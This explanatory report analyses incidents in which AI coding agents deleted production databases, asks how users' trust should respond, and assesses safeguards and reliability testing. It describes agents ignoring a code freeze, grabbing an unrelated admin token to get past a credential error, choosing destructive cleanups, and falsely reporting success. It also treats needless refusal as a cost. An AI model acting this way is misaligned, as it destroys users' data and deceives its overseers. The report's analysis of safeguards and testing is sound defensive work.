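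A third study, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), asked people to choose between agents whose work was equally good. In 88.3% of comparisons, they preferred the agent that intervened only as far as they wanted. One participant thought an agent would need a long run of good behavior to make up for a single mistake.

### Broken instructions, false reports and ordinary bugs

The agent studies suggest, but can't establish, that an ignored instruction or a false report reduces trust in an agent more than a bug that does equal damage. Mittal and colleagues left out plain failures of ability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem, and their scenarios differ in how much harm the agent does. In the OpenClaw study, the agent never ignored an instruction.

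*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment to compare how the two kinds of violation affect trust. A person and a robot search for targets and share a team score. In one version, the robot picks red targets, which lose the team 100 points. In the other, it picks pink targets, which lose the team the same 100 points but add them to the robot's own score. Each round, the person decides whether to accept the robot's result before seeing it, so the experiment measures reliance as well as stated trust. The paper reports no results, but it cites a 2018 report by Clark in which integrity violations by machines reduced trust more than failures of competence did.

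Other evidence from robots is limited. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that moral trust fell significantly after a robot's violation (p = 0.003), but trust in its performance did not (p = 0.07). With only 14 people in the analysis, these results don't show that moral trust fell more than trust in performance. By contrast, a meta-analysis of 69 studies, summarized in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust.

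Researchers could stage three versions of an accident in which a coding agent deletes a table in a test system. In the first, a bug would cause the deletion. In the second, the agent would delete the table because it disregarded an instruction. In the third, the same bug would cause the deletion, but the agent would then report that all was well. Researchers could then measure what permissions developers gave the agent the next day.

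Users have good reason to react more strongly to the last two versions. A bug in a migration script is mainly evidence about migration scripts. An ignored instruction is evidence that written limits may fail on any task, including tasks where the user has no other protection. A false report raises the cost of every other error because it delays discovery. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a bug, which costs $50 to fix if the agent reports it and $2,000 if a customer finds it. If the agent reports every bug, the expected cost per change is

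0.05 × $50 = $2.50

If it falsely reports success in a fifth of those cases, the cost rises to

0.05 × (0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $2,000) = $22

The agent writes no more bugs than before, but relying on its work now costs almost nine times as much. A user who loses more trust after a false report than after a bug may therefore be judging the risk correctly, without making any moral judgment about the software.

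### Whether software can have integrity

Researchers already ask people about the integrity of software. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) includes questions on whether an AI assistant "is honest" and has integrity. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites a finding that developers base their trust in code generators on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence. Users who call a program honest could mean only that its statements are usually true, so these answers don't show that they regard it as a moral agent.

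*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) attributes integrity to the people who design, deploy and govern AI systems, while citing evidence that users judge chatbots much as they judge other people. Integrity can mean keeping to stated rules and reporting work accurately, which can be measured in an agent and matters whatever one thinks about machine minds. It can also mean being open to blame for breaking a rule, which seems to require someone who could have chosen otherwise. Users can sensibly demand that an agent follow rules and report accurately, and blame the company that sells it when it doesn't.

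The usual reason for forgiving incompetence is also weaker for software. An accountant who makes a mistake may have been tired and can learn from it, but a coding agent doesn't get tired, and the same request could produce the same error tomorrow, for any user, unless someone changes the model or its set-up. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people think humans are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. If users believe the same about agents, a bug could reduce their trust in an agent more than it would reduce their trust in a colleague. The loss of trust after a bug would then be closer to the loss after a violated instruction.

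### Apologies, promises and repeated failures

Apologies and explanations can restore some trust in a machine, but they work less well as failures accumulate. In experiments by Esterwood and Robert (2023), summarized in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a robot violated people's trust three times, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored its trustworthiness afterward. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that because the robot kept failing, people may not have had time to regain trust between violations.

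*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response to its failure. Coding agents run the same risk because they readily write that they will never repeat a mistake. The next session may start without any record of that promise, and even if the promise is saved in a note, the model might not follow it. A company can prevent another database deletion much more reliably by removing the agent's permission to delete databases.

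Explanations are more useful to a developer when they identify something that can be fixed. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that users of language-model chatbots broadly preferred apologies that included an explanation, although the study had no condition without an apology. But an explanation can restore trust without being true. In a robot navigation task in *When Robots Say No*, the most effective explanation blamed external factors, and the least effective blamed the robot's integrity. Training a coding agent to write whatever restores the most trust could therefore teach it to blame external factors, such as the database, even when the agent was at fault.

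### When a collapse of trust is rational

Suppose an engineer believes that an agent will delete the production database in one of every 100,000 sessions, and that a deletion would cost $500,000. The expected loss per session is

$500,000 × 1/100,000 = $5

The agent then deletes the database, and the engineer raises the estimate to one in 1,000:

$500,000 × 1/1,000 = $500

If each session saves $30 worth of the engineer's time, the agent was worth using before the deletion and is far too expensive afterwards. It can be correct to raise the estimated risk a hundredfold after one event. Suppose the engineer had thought there was a 1% chance that the set-up had a hole, such as a token with too many permissions, and that with such a hole the agent would delete the database once in 1,000 sessions. Without the hole, deletion would be impossible. The original estimate was therefore 1% of 1/1,000,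 or 1 in 100,000 per session. The deletion proves that the hole exists, so the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000.

A vendor might start from the same expected loss of $5, but if its records show 100 deletions in 10 million comparable sessions, one more deletion raises that estimate to only $5.05. The size of a rational reaction therefore depends on how much evidence supported the earlier trust. Most individual developers have only their own sessions as evidence, so they have reason to react more sharply than the vendor.

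The same reasoning explains why trust returns slowly. Suppose someone repairs the set-up and the engineer is 90% sure that the repair worked. The expected loss falls to $50, which is still more than the session saves. Each session without a deletion makes the engineer slightly more confident in the repair. By Bayes' rule, the expected loss falls below $30 after about 550 such sessions and returns to $5 after about 2,400, which would take nearly two years at five sessions a working day.

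An engineer who can inspect the repair doesn't have to wait that long. Checking that the token can no longer delete anything takes minutes and is much better evidence than hundreds of sessions without an incident. Until then, the engineer can keep using the agent without production credentials, since the $500 applies only to sessions in which the agent could reach the database.

### From small stakes to live systems

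Almost nothing was at risk in these experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could lose a bonus of a few dollars, Kim and colleagues' participants evaluated an actor, and the OpenClaw agent sent its email from a test account. Engineers may well react in the same direction, particularly in disliking irreversible actions without a preview and penalizing false statements, but there is little reason to expect the effects to be the same size.

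The pattern of failure is also different. Participants in the forecasting studies repeatedly saw the model's forecasts miss by some amount within an hour. An engineer may see an agent work acceptably for months before one disaster, then weigh that record against the disaster while colleagues ask what happened.

Engineers also have more options than participants did. They can read the log, find the cause, restrict a token or add a backup, while the forecasters could only choose between the model's forecasts and their own. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos of people programming with AI, describes their trust as granular and dependent on reviewing the code. A single rating of trust in "the agent" would leave out much of this detail. Pressure from employers, which the experiments lack, could also keep engineers using an agent after their trust in it has fallen.

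## Whether the agent or its set-up is at fault, and which safeguards help

Engineers accidentally deleted production databases long before they had AI agents. Bytebase, which sells database tools, calls it "the oldest story in the book". If the incidents involving agents are the same kind of accident, the agent is incidental. Anyone with broad credentials will eventually cause a loss, and no backup will be safe if they can access them all, so a company should fix its set-up and worry less about the agent.

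### The case for an ordinary operations failure

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Railway's own support forum. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a storage volume and asked for help in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the API's documentation stated, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website. It is unknown whether an agent sent the deletion request, but anyone using the API faced the same hazard. Yet Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

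The DataTalks.Club accident fits the argument even better. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), Grigorev explains that he put a new website into the same Terraform set-up as his course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left behind the state file, Terraform's record of what it has already built, so Terraform started building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.

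Grigorev wanted only the duplicates deleted, and meanwhile fetched the old state file. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and said it would clean up with `terraform destroy`, which removes everything the state file lists. This sounded logical to him, so he let it run. "This incident was my fault," he writes, and Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to the mistake on the new laptop. A tired engineer working without an agent could easily have done the same.

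Amazon makes a similar argument about Kiro, blaming the badly configured role. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the incident was "not an AI autonomy issue". According to Gizmodo, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". That claim goes further than the evidence. A badly configured role could let any tool tear down an environment, but the agent's involvement is a coincidence only if other tools were about as likely to do it. Amazon's statement includes no figures on how likely that was.

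### What an agent changes

An agent that is as careful as an engineer will still probably cause an accident sooner if it makes more changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 destroys something important. An engineer who makes ten changes a day for 250 working days has a 22% chance of at least one such accident in the year. An agent that makes 100 changes a day at the same error rate has a 92% chance. A weakness that might not have caused an accident for years will probably cause one within months.

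Speed matters mainly because it lets an agent take more actions. A script written by a person would have deleted files just as fast as the agent in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, and a request to delete a storage volume takes the same time whoever sends it.

The agents' response to obstacles is harder to dismiss. At PocketOS, the agent hit a credential mismatch and searched for a token. At DataTalks.Club, the agent found it could not finish the clean-up one way and switched to a far more destructive one. Abdelwahab argues that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. He gives no data, and Railway benefits from stressing the agent's role, but both episodes fit his description.

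Agents also break rules more often than a person probably would. The Replit agent changed code during the freeze after eleven warnings in capitals, by the count of Lemkin's company, SaaStr. An employee who did that would be in serious trouble, whatever permissions the employer had left open.

Finally, vendors encourage people to let agents work unsupervised. Crane had paid for the most capable model and written safety rules, and he quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy production systems. Two months after Lemkin's loss, Replit (2025) introduced autonomy settings, the highest of which, "Max", allowed completely autonomous planning. Customers who rely on an advertised protection are less careless than those who never thought about protection. This is especially true of Replit's customers, many of whom use it because they are not developers.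 Lemkin's team had never imagined that the test and live versions shared a single database.

One way to judge whether the agent or its set-up was at fault is to imagine a careful engineer in the agent's place. DataTalks.Club might well have lost its database anyway. At PocketOS, the engineer would have had to take a token from an unrelated file and delete a storage volume to fix a credential problem, which is possible but odd. Hardly any engineer would have kept working during the Replit freeze. Even with the same agents, though, a separate database at Replit and backups out of the agent's reach at the other two would have prevented lasting losses. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, seems right to call the poorly supervised agent only one ingredient at PocketOS. The agent's behavior made at least two of the losses more likely, but the set-up is the better thing to change,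 since a company can change its own permissions in an afternoon and cannot retrain the model.

The parties' statements mostly follow their interests. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and says little about why his newest recoverable backup was three months old. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames access controls. Grigorev is the exception. He blames himself, and his account deserves more weight because it embarrasses him. Whom they blame has had surprisingly little influence on the remedies, though. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, while Amazon has tightened access for people.

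### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a judgment on whether each safeguard, working as intended, would have prevented lasting damage. "Home directory" is the December 2025 case in which Claude Code deleted a user's home directory.

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Home directory | AWS and Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Perhaps | Unknown |
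| Separate production data | Yes | Only with separate credentials | Probably | No | Unknown |
| Narrow credentials or a sandbox | Yes | Yes, if they ruled out deleting production | Hard in a shared set-up | Mostly | Yes, by Amazon's account |
| Delayed or blocked deletion | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Independent backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No data loss reported |
| Review before deployment | No | No | Probably | No | Probably |
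| Asking the user | Perhaps | Perhaps | Doubtful, since Grigorev let the announced command run | Perhaps | Unknown |

#### Written instructions

A written rule takes little effort to add and prevents some mistakes. In Qu and colleagues' paired test, agents overstepped far less often when the prompt stated the scope. But the agent can still do everything it could do before. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, likewise concludes that the damage an agent can do depends on the authority it has, not on its instructions. Replit's planning-only mode lets users discuss ideas without risking changes, but SaaStr points out that it doesn't enforce a code freeze once the agent resumes work.

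#### Separate production data

Separating the development and production databases protects live data from mistakes made during development, and it would have prevented the Replit deletion. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit released a beta version of the separation within a week. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it only through a copy. Some copied projects, however, kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut down the shared databases in June 2026.

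Separating the development and live databases means that users must pay for a second database and edit live data by hand. One route into production remains, because when a user publishes, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers to test them on a copy and waits for approval.

Separation would have cost Grigorev the $5 to $10 a month he was trying to save. But separating environments in name only is not enough. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent's token also worked in production. Antipov draws the same lesson about unlimited permissions from the July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one.

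#### Narrow credentials

A credential that doesn't permit a dangerous action blocks it, whatever the agent decides. But the PocketOS case shows that limiting a credential to one environment may not be enough. Railway's narrowest ordinary token covers a whole project environment, so if the web domains Crane wanted to manage belonged to production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete its volume. Crane's demand that tokens also be limited by operation is therefore reasonable.

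Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, with a short-lived permission for one named change when the agent needs it. Salomon and colleagues propose much the same for the team whose agents dropped two scratch tables. These limits cause delays. Jarmak also cites a company whose agents made decisions from incomplete information because their permissions were too narrow. Giving agents wide permission to read and little permission to write avoids most of this problem, although an agent can disclose anything it can read.

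A sandbox does a similar job on the developer's own machine. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes one in which commands can read the whole disk, write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and use the network only with approval. Similar limits would have saved most of the deleted home directory, though not the project folders named in the same command. At PocketOS, the agent could still have read the token, but it would have needed approval before sending the request. The competing editor Zed also blocks writing to a project's git history by default.

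#### Delayed deletion and independent backups

Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, however they are requested, and also delays deleting backups. The drawbacks seem small. In August 2026, a customer called meirelon saw volumes still listed after deleting them, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

The delay applies to deleting whole volumes, not to changes made inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, who had wiped a production database with a single command, asked Railway to recover the data as it had for PocketOS. Someone replied that the cases were very different, because Railway had restored PocketOS from a snapshot it keeps in case someone deletes a volume.

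Backups cover both cases if they are out of the agent's reach. Suppose the live data and the backup each have a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If the same command deletes both, the chance is still one in 100, and the second copy has added nothing. Jarmak therefore argues that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete backups or shorten how long they are kept.

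Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a simple query to test it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes, and because the copy is then stopped, he pays only for its storage. A similar test might have revealed the backup failure that left the Swedish television producers without a copy of their edit. Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, which prevents the database from being deleted until someone turns the protection off. The 10% in his title is the price of faster support from Amazon, which he bought during the emergency.

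#### Review before deployment

Before changes reach production, reviewers can catch bad code and plans that would remove too much. Grigorev spotted his first mistake by reading a list of resources. He now has the agent prepare a plan, which he reads and runs himself. But code review can't stop an agent from acting directly on the live system, as the agents did at Replit and PocketOS.

Amazon's new rule addresses the problem more directly, because it requires peer review for production access itself. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. Such rules also need to be enforced. The Verge reports that Kiro's changes already needed two people's approval in normal use, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* adds that Amazon's own Kiro users had not always had its code reviewed. Review is also the safeguard whose demands on people's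 time grow fastest, because they have more to review as agents produce more.

#### Asking the user

A confirmation works if the person reads it and understands what the command will do. Grigorev could have stopped `terraform destroy` when the agent announced it, but he misunderstood what it would delete, so a formal request for approval might not have helped. Vendor advice on confirmations conflicts. After a user lost files, a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times* recommended turning on confirmation for every terminal command. In its February 2026 post on sandboxing, Cursor argued that people soon stop inspecting such requests, particularly when they run several agents at once. For most people, Cursor's *Run Modes* now recommends a setting that asks for confirmation less often.

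Asking for approval of fewer, larger decisions would probably reconcile these. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater", and Jarmak suggests approving a whole deployment plan at once while keeping deletion as a separate decision. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, does not meet this requirement because an agent can type a name. A text message to the owner's phone would work better.

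### Whether the vendors' fixes have worked

No vendor appears to have published a count of damaging actions before and after its changes. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but this measures interruptions, not accidents. Jarmak found no controlled comparison of the containment practices that the review recommends. The review also ranked 52 practices by how much was at stake, and those with higher stakes were no more likely to have strong evidence behind them (correlation −0.004).

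This is less serious than it sounds, because a permission can be tested directly. In Jarmak's procedure, the tester tries the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary credentials and confirms that the system refuses it, then confirms that the temporary credentials allow the intended change and nothing destructive beyond it. This shows that the system blocks one route on the day of the test, so the test needs repeating whenever permissions change. Abdelwahab's assurance that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward" is believable in this sense, for volumes deleted through Railway's API.

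Railway could also measure the benefit fairly easily by counting the deletions that customers reverse within the 48 hours, since the old API might have made those losses permanent. Counting how many of the reversed deletions came from agents would give the first real figure for accidents that a safeguard had prevented.

### Three positions on production use

The most cautious position is that agents are not ready for production yet. After its loss, SaaStr recommended using them for prototypes and non-critical applications, and using traditional development for business-critical systems until the industry matures. Lemkin told Fortune that Replit's changes were important steps but that such tools were not quite ready for many commercial uses, according to The Weekly Swarm. This position holds only if the remaining risk outweighs the benefit even after a company applies the available safeguards,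 or if the people using the agent cannot apply them. The second condition is more plausible, since a salesperson who builds an application by describing it has no obvious way to check a token's permissions. The position is now harder to defend for an experienced team, given the large agent-written programs already in use.

Others would allow agents to do only bounded and reversible work. Zed sandboxes its agent by default because, it says, agents can't be trusted to judge what a user would want, and Grigorev's new routine amounts to the same policy. Supporters must assume that somebody knows where the boundary is, which PocketOS and Amazon did not, and that the work can be reversed. Sent emails and leaked passwords can't be recalled, even if a database can be restored from a backup.

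Amazon's and Railway's statements imply that agents are ready for production given normal engineering discipline. That requires companies to have this discipline already and to keep up with the volume of agents' work. Even Amazon, which has systematically reviewed its operational errors for more than two decades, gave an engineer a role with more access than anyone expected. A five-person company is unlikely to do better by relying on care alone.

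The second position currently has the most support, and the third comes close to it in practice once permissions enforce the discipline. The two still differ on irreversible actions. Someone who considers agents ready would let them take such actions after ordinary review, while someone with the stricter view would have the agent prepare the action and a person carry it out.

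## What reliability testing would have to cover

Before a company lets an agent take irreversible actions in production, it would want evidence that the agent rarely destroys anything. Even if a team runs 500 test sessions and nothing goes wrong, the agent could cause a dozen accidents a month once the team uses it for real work.

### How much a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

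(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies the highest remaining rate to a team that runs 2,000 sessions a month.

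| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures to expect at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 a month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 a month |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every five months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every four years |

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Demonstrating that would take 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure.

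Small tests are worst at detecting rare, serious failures, which matter most here. In the public session logs, agents did damage that was hard to reverse about once per 1,870 sessions. An agent with that rate would have a 77% chance of completing 500 runs without such an accident. A single failure also increases the number of runs needed, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. A team that saw one accident would need about 47,000 runs in total to show a rate below one in 10,000.

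The formula also assumes that the test detects every failure. If the program or model that grades the runs catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles. The grader's accuracy is hard to check when failures are rare. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 results contains only two real defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Anyone checking a grader therefore has to collect failures deliberately.

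### Why variants of one task are not independent runs

Few teams can write 30,000 different jobs, so they write a small number and vary the names, wording and folder layout. Suppose an agent handles 99% of job types perfectly and always destroys data in the other 1%. A test with 500 different jobs would expose the problem more than 99% of the time. A test with ten jobs in 50 variants each also has 500 runs, but it would miss the problem about 90% of the time, because that is how often ten jobs would include none of the bad ones (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

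The 500 scenarios in OverEager-Bench come from 101 hand-written ones. If all the variants of a scenario had the same outcome, a run with no failures on the whole benchmark would rule out only failure rates above 3%. Real agents are less consistent than that, since a change of wording can turn a success into a failure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates randomness in the model's replies from variation in the choice of test items, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. Repeating a job many times reduces only the uncertainty from that randomness. NIST has also published a statistical method, AI 800-3, that breaks down the variation in scores and estimates how difficult each item is. NIST demonstrated it on 22 models with three sets of questions, so it would need adapting for agents that change files and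 databases.

A team can skip most of the test runs by testing only dangerous situations. Suppose one session in 100 gives the agent a chance to destroy something, and the agent is harmless in the other 99. To show fewer than one accident per 10,000 sessions, the team then needs to show an accident rate below 1% in the dangerous sessions, which takes 300 clean runs instead of 30,000. But this saving depends on the one-in-100 figure being right. If the true figure is one in 20, the same 300 runs show only that the accident rate is below one in 2,000 sessions.

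### What a test has to vary and record

The twelve metrics from Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent and predictable an agent is. A test for production access also needs scenarios based on the ways agents have caused damage. The test should run these scenarios on disposable copies of real systems and compare each copy's state before and after.

In every scenario, the record should include dangerous attempts that a control blocked. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a near-miss as an event where no incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Blocked attempts fit this definition. If controls stop nine attempts out of ten, counting all attempts gives the team ten times as many events to learn from as counting only accidents.

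#### Vague requests and stopping to ask

Unclear targets caused most of the problems in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, so a test should keep the system the same and vary how precisely the request identifies its target. For instance, an account could hold three storage volumes with random identifiers, and the user could ask the agent to remove "the old staging volume". The test would record which volume the agent deleted and whether it checked the contents first.

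A test of whether an agent asks when it should has to penalize needless questions as well as missing ones. The request "cancel my job" is a good test case. If the account has one running job, the agent should cancel it. If there are three, the agent should ask which one and wait for the answer. An agent that asks equally often in both cases isn't telling them apart, even if its overall rate of questions looks cautious.

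#### Limits that must hold through a long session

Most tests give the agent one task in a fresh session, but the Princeton researchers list how errors build up over long sessions as a research priority. To test whether an early instruction survives, the user could say at the start that nothing may be pushed to the shared copy of the project, then assign dozens of ordinary jobs until the harness has shortened the session's text at least twice. The last job would be one that normally ends with pushing the changes.

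Testers can compare the long sessions with new ones in which the agent does the same job straight after receiving the instruction. If the agent pushes despite the instruction in 8% of the long sessions and 1% of the short ones, it probably follows the instruction less reliably as the session grows. Long runs cost more, though, and 100 of them without a violation rule out only violation rates above 3%.

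#### Misleading surroundings and failing tools

Since Claude Opus 5 once mistook a production database for a test one, the test environment should include some wrong labels. A settings file could label a database "test" although its newest rows are customer orders from the past hour. When the user asks for a reset of the test data, the agent should look at the rows before erasing them. A second version of the scenario, with a correct label, would show whether the agent still resets the data when it is safe to do so.

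Tests should include tool failures that an agent could make worse by trying to get past them. In one test, a command that charges a customer could succeed but report that it timed out. An agent that retries without checking the account would charge the customer twice. In another, the agent's credential could expire while a working administrator token sits in an unrelated file, as at PocketOS. Tests have to record how the agent got past the fault as well as whether it finished the task.

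#### Irreversible operations and recovery

UnderSpecBench signaled higher stakes only through the wording of the request. A stronger test would change the system itself. Researchers could give the agent the same request to rebuild a table in each of two databases, one with a backup from that morning and one with none. They would record whether the agent looks for a backup, makes one, or asks before proceeding. An agent that behaves identically in both databases isn't taking reversibility into account.

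Some mistakes will get through anyway, so researchers should also stage one and watch what the agent does next. For example, they could cut the connection halfway through a change to a database's structure, then start a new session. The agent should find out which steps took effect before it repeats any. Jarmak's procedure interrupts the work at five points, including after an action takes effect but before the agent records it.

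The time until the system is safe again and the amount of data lost are worth recording. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even though it depends on credentials that, if compromised, would also make recovery impossible. A realistic test would therefore remove everything a real accident would remove, including any backup the agent could reach.

#### Truthful reports

Testing would have to cover false reports, because they keep users from looking for damage. Researchers could shut down a service that a new feature needs, so that the agent can't check whether the feature works, and then compare the agent's final message with the state of the system. The agent should report that it didn't complete the check.

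Counting the tasks for which an agent submits work can't replace this comparison. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

#### Useful work refused

An agent that refuses everything would pass any test that measures only harm. Each dangerous scenario therefore needs a counterpart in which the user has clearly authorized the same operation. The test should measure how often the agent declines, stalls or asks unnecessary questions in these authorized cases.

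Suppose a team runs 2,000 sessions a month, an accident costs $50,000, and a useful session saves $30. A new version of the agent halves the accident rate from one in 10,000 sessions to one in 20,000. That avoids 0.1 accidents a month on average, worth $5,000. If the new version also refuses an extra 5% of legitimate requests, the team loses 100 × $30 = $3,000 and is still $2,000 a month better off. If it refuses an extra 10%, the team loses $6,000 and is $1,000 a month worse off than with the old version. A score that measured only harm would be the same in both cases.

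### Bounded claims about one deployment

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, harness, tools and credentials. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to state what has and hasn't been shown about such a combination. The working draft, dated September 2026, comes from a group at MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. MLCommons (2025) had asked its community what evaluations someone would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

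The proposal replaces the question "Is this agent reliable?" with a claim that the agent works reliably inside a stated boundary. For a deployment *D*, the boundary is

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the degree of autonomy, *O* is the setting the agent works in, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and *C* is the controls around the agent. Hsu and colleagues specify these for a coding agent at a bank.

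| Part of the claim | Coding-agent example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: the agent does multi-step work, but a person approves every merge to a protected branch and every deployment |
| Setting | Internal software development, within a specified set of repositories, build tools and review processes |
| Permitted actions | Read code, run tests, draft code, open and comment on pull requests (proposals to merge a change) |
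| Prohibited actions | Merge, deploy, alter branch protection or access controls, change the build pipeline, access secrets |
| Required controls | Human approval to merge, a repository token with the least access needed, full logging |
| Minimum results | No attempted catastrophic action, no unrecoverable tool failures, and adequate recognition of when a request is out of bounds |
| Expiry | One month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially |

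The tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads and suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. A deployment's tier depends on how people use it as well as on the setting the bank chooses. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, a deployment set up as T2 counts as T3, where the agent works alone and asks for help when it thinks it needs to. Evidence for T2 includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch harmless but wrong proposals planted to test them.

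Every other part of the claim can also fail a test. A token that allows merging would contradict the example even if the agent had never merged anything. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish between a claim the bank has compiled from its own documents, one it has tested itself, and one an independent assessor has tested. The overall level is the lowest reached for any part of the boundary, so careful testing of the token can't raise it while the approval process is untested.

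This seems a better basis for granting access than a general score, because it connects each permission to something a tester can check. But the coding example excludes customer-facing systems and production deployment, where most of the serious incidents happened. A claim that covered deployment would have to permit a class of action that the draft grades as irreversible and "risk-amplifying".

The draft also doesn't specify how many runs are enough, which Hsu and colleagues list as an open question. Because of the one-month expiry, the runs would have to be repeated every month. That would be impractical for a team that runs 2,000 sessions a month, since 30,000 test runs are equivalent to 15 months of use. A monthly claim about rare disasters therefore has to rest mainly on the controls. A tester can establish in a few attempts, for example, whether a token can delete a database.

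The claim is also weak because it depends on a complete list of what the agent can reach. PocketOS's founder didn't know what the stray token could do, and even an honest inventory might have left it out. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of any deployment whose owner can't list every tool, whatever its claimed tier. They describe compiling profiles for real deployments as the next step, so nobody yet knows how well the format predicts accidents.

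### What standards bodies have issued

No standards body appears to have set a reliability requirement for coding agents. The closest official guidance on measurement is NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026 but does not seem to have published a final version. NIST also expects to issue guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

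The Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, and to recommend that testers report worst-case outcomes and how much severity varies, alongside averages. They also want testers to release full transcripts, since a final score can hide violations the agent committed along the way.

NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its own best-practice document in July 2026. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes tests of agents because they raise additional questions about reliability, harnesses and sandboxes. It refers readers to other sources for those tests, including NIST's draft, a METR protocol and the work of Rabanser and colleagues. Members did discuss the difficulties of testing agents when they met in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions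 in AI measurement* (2026).

NIST is also adapting its catalog of security controls to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last of five, with the whole series due for completion in 2027. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the agent volumes as proposals. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since September.)

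The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA is more immediately useful to someone operating an agent. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly. This is close to what "unauthorized action" means in disputes over coding agents. Its ten voluntary practices include testing controls before relying on them, rehearsing incident response, and verifying containment before restarting an agent. But the guide is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, and it leaves common severity scores to future work.

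The international standards are either at an earlier stage or more general. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) was close to publication in August 2025. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* would be more relevant because it is meant to provide reliability metrics and a statistical procedure, but in November 2024 the project had only reached an opening ballot.

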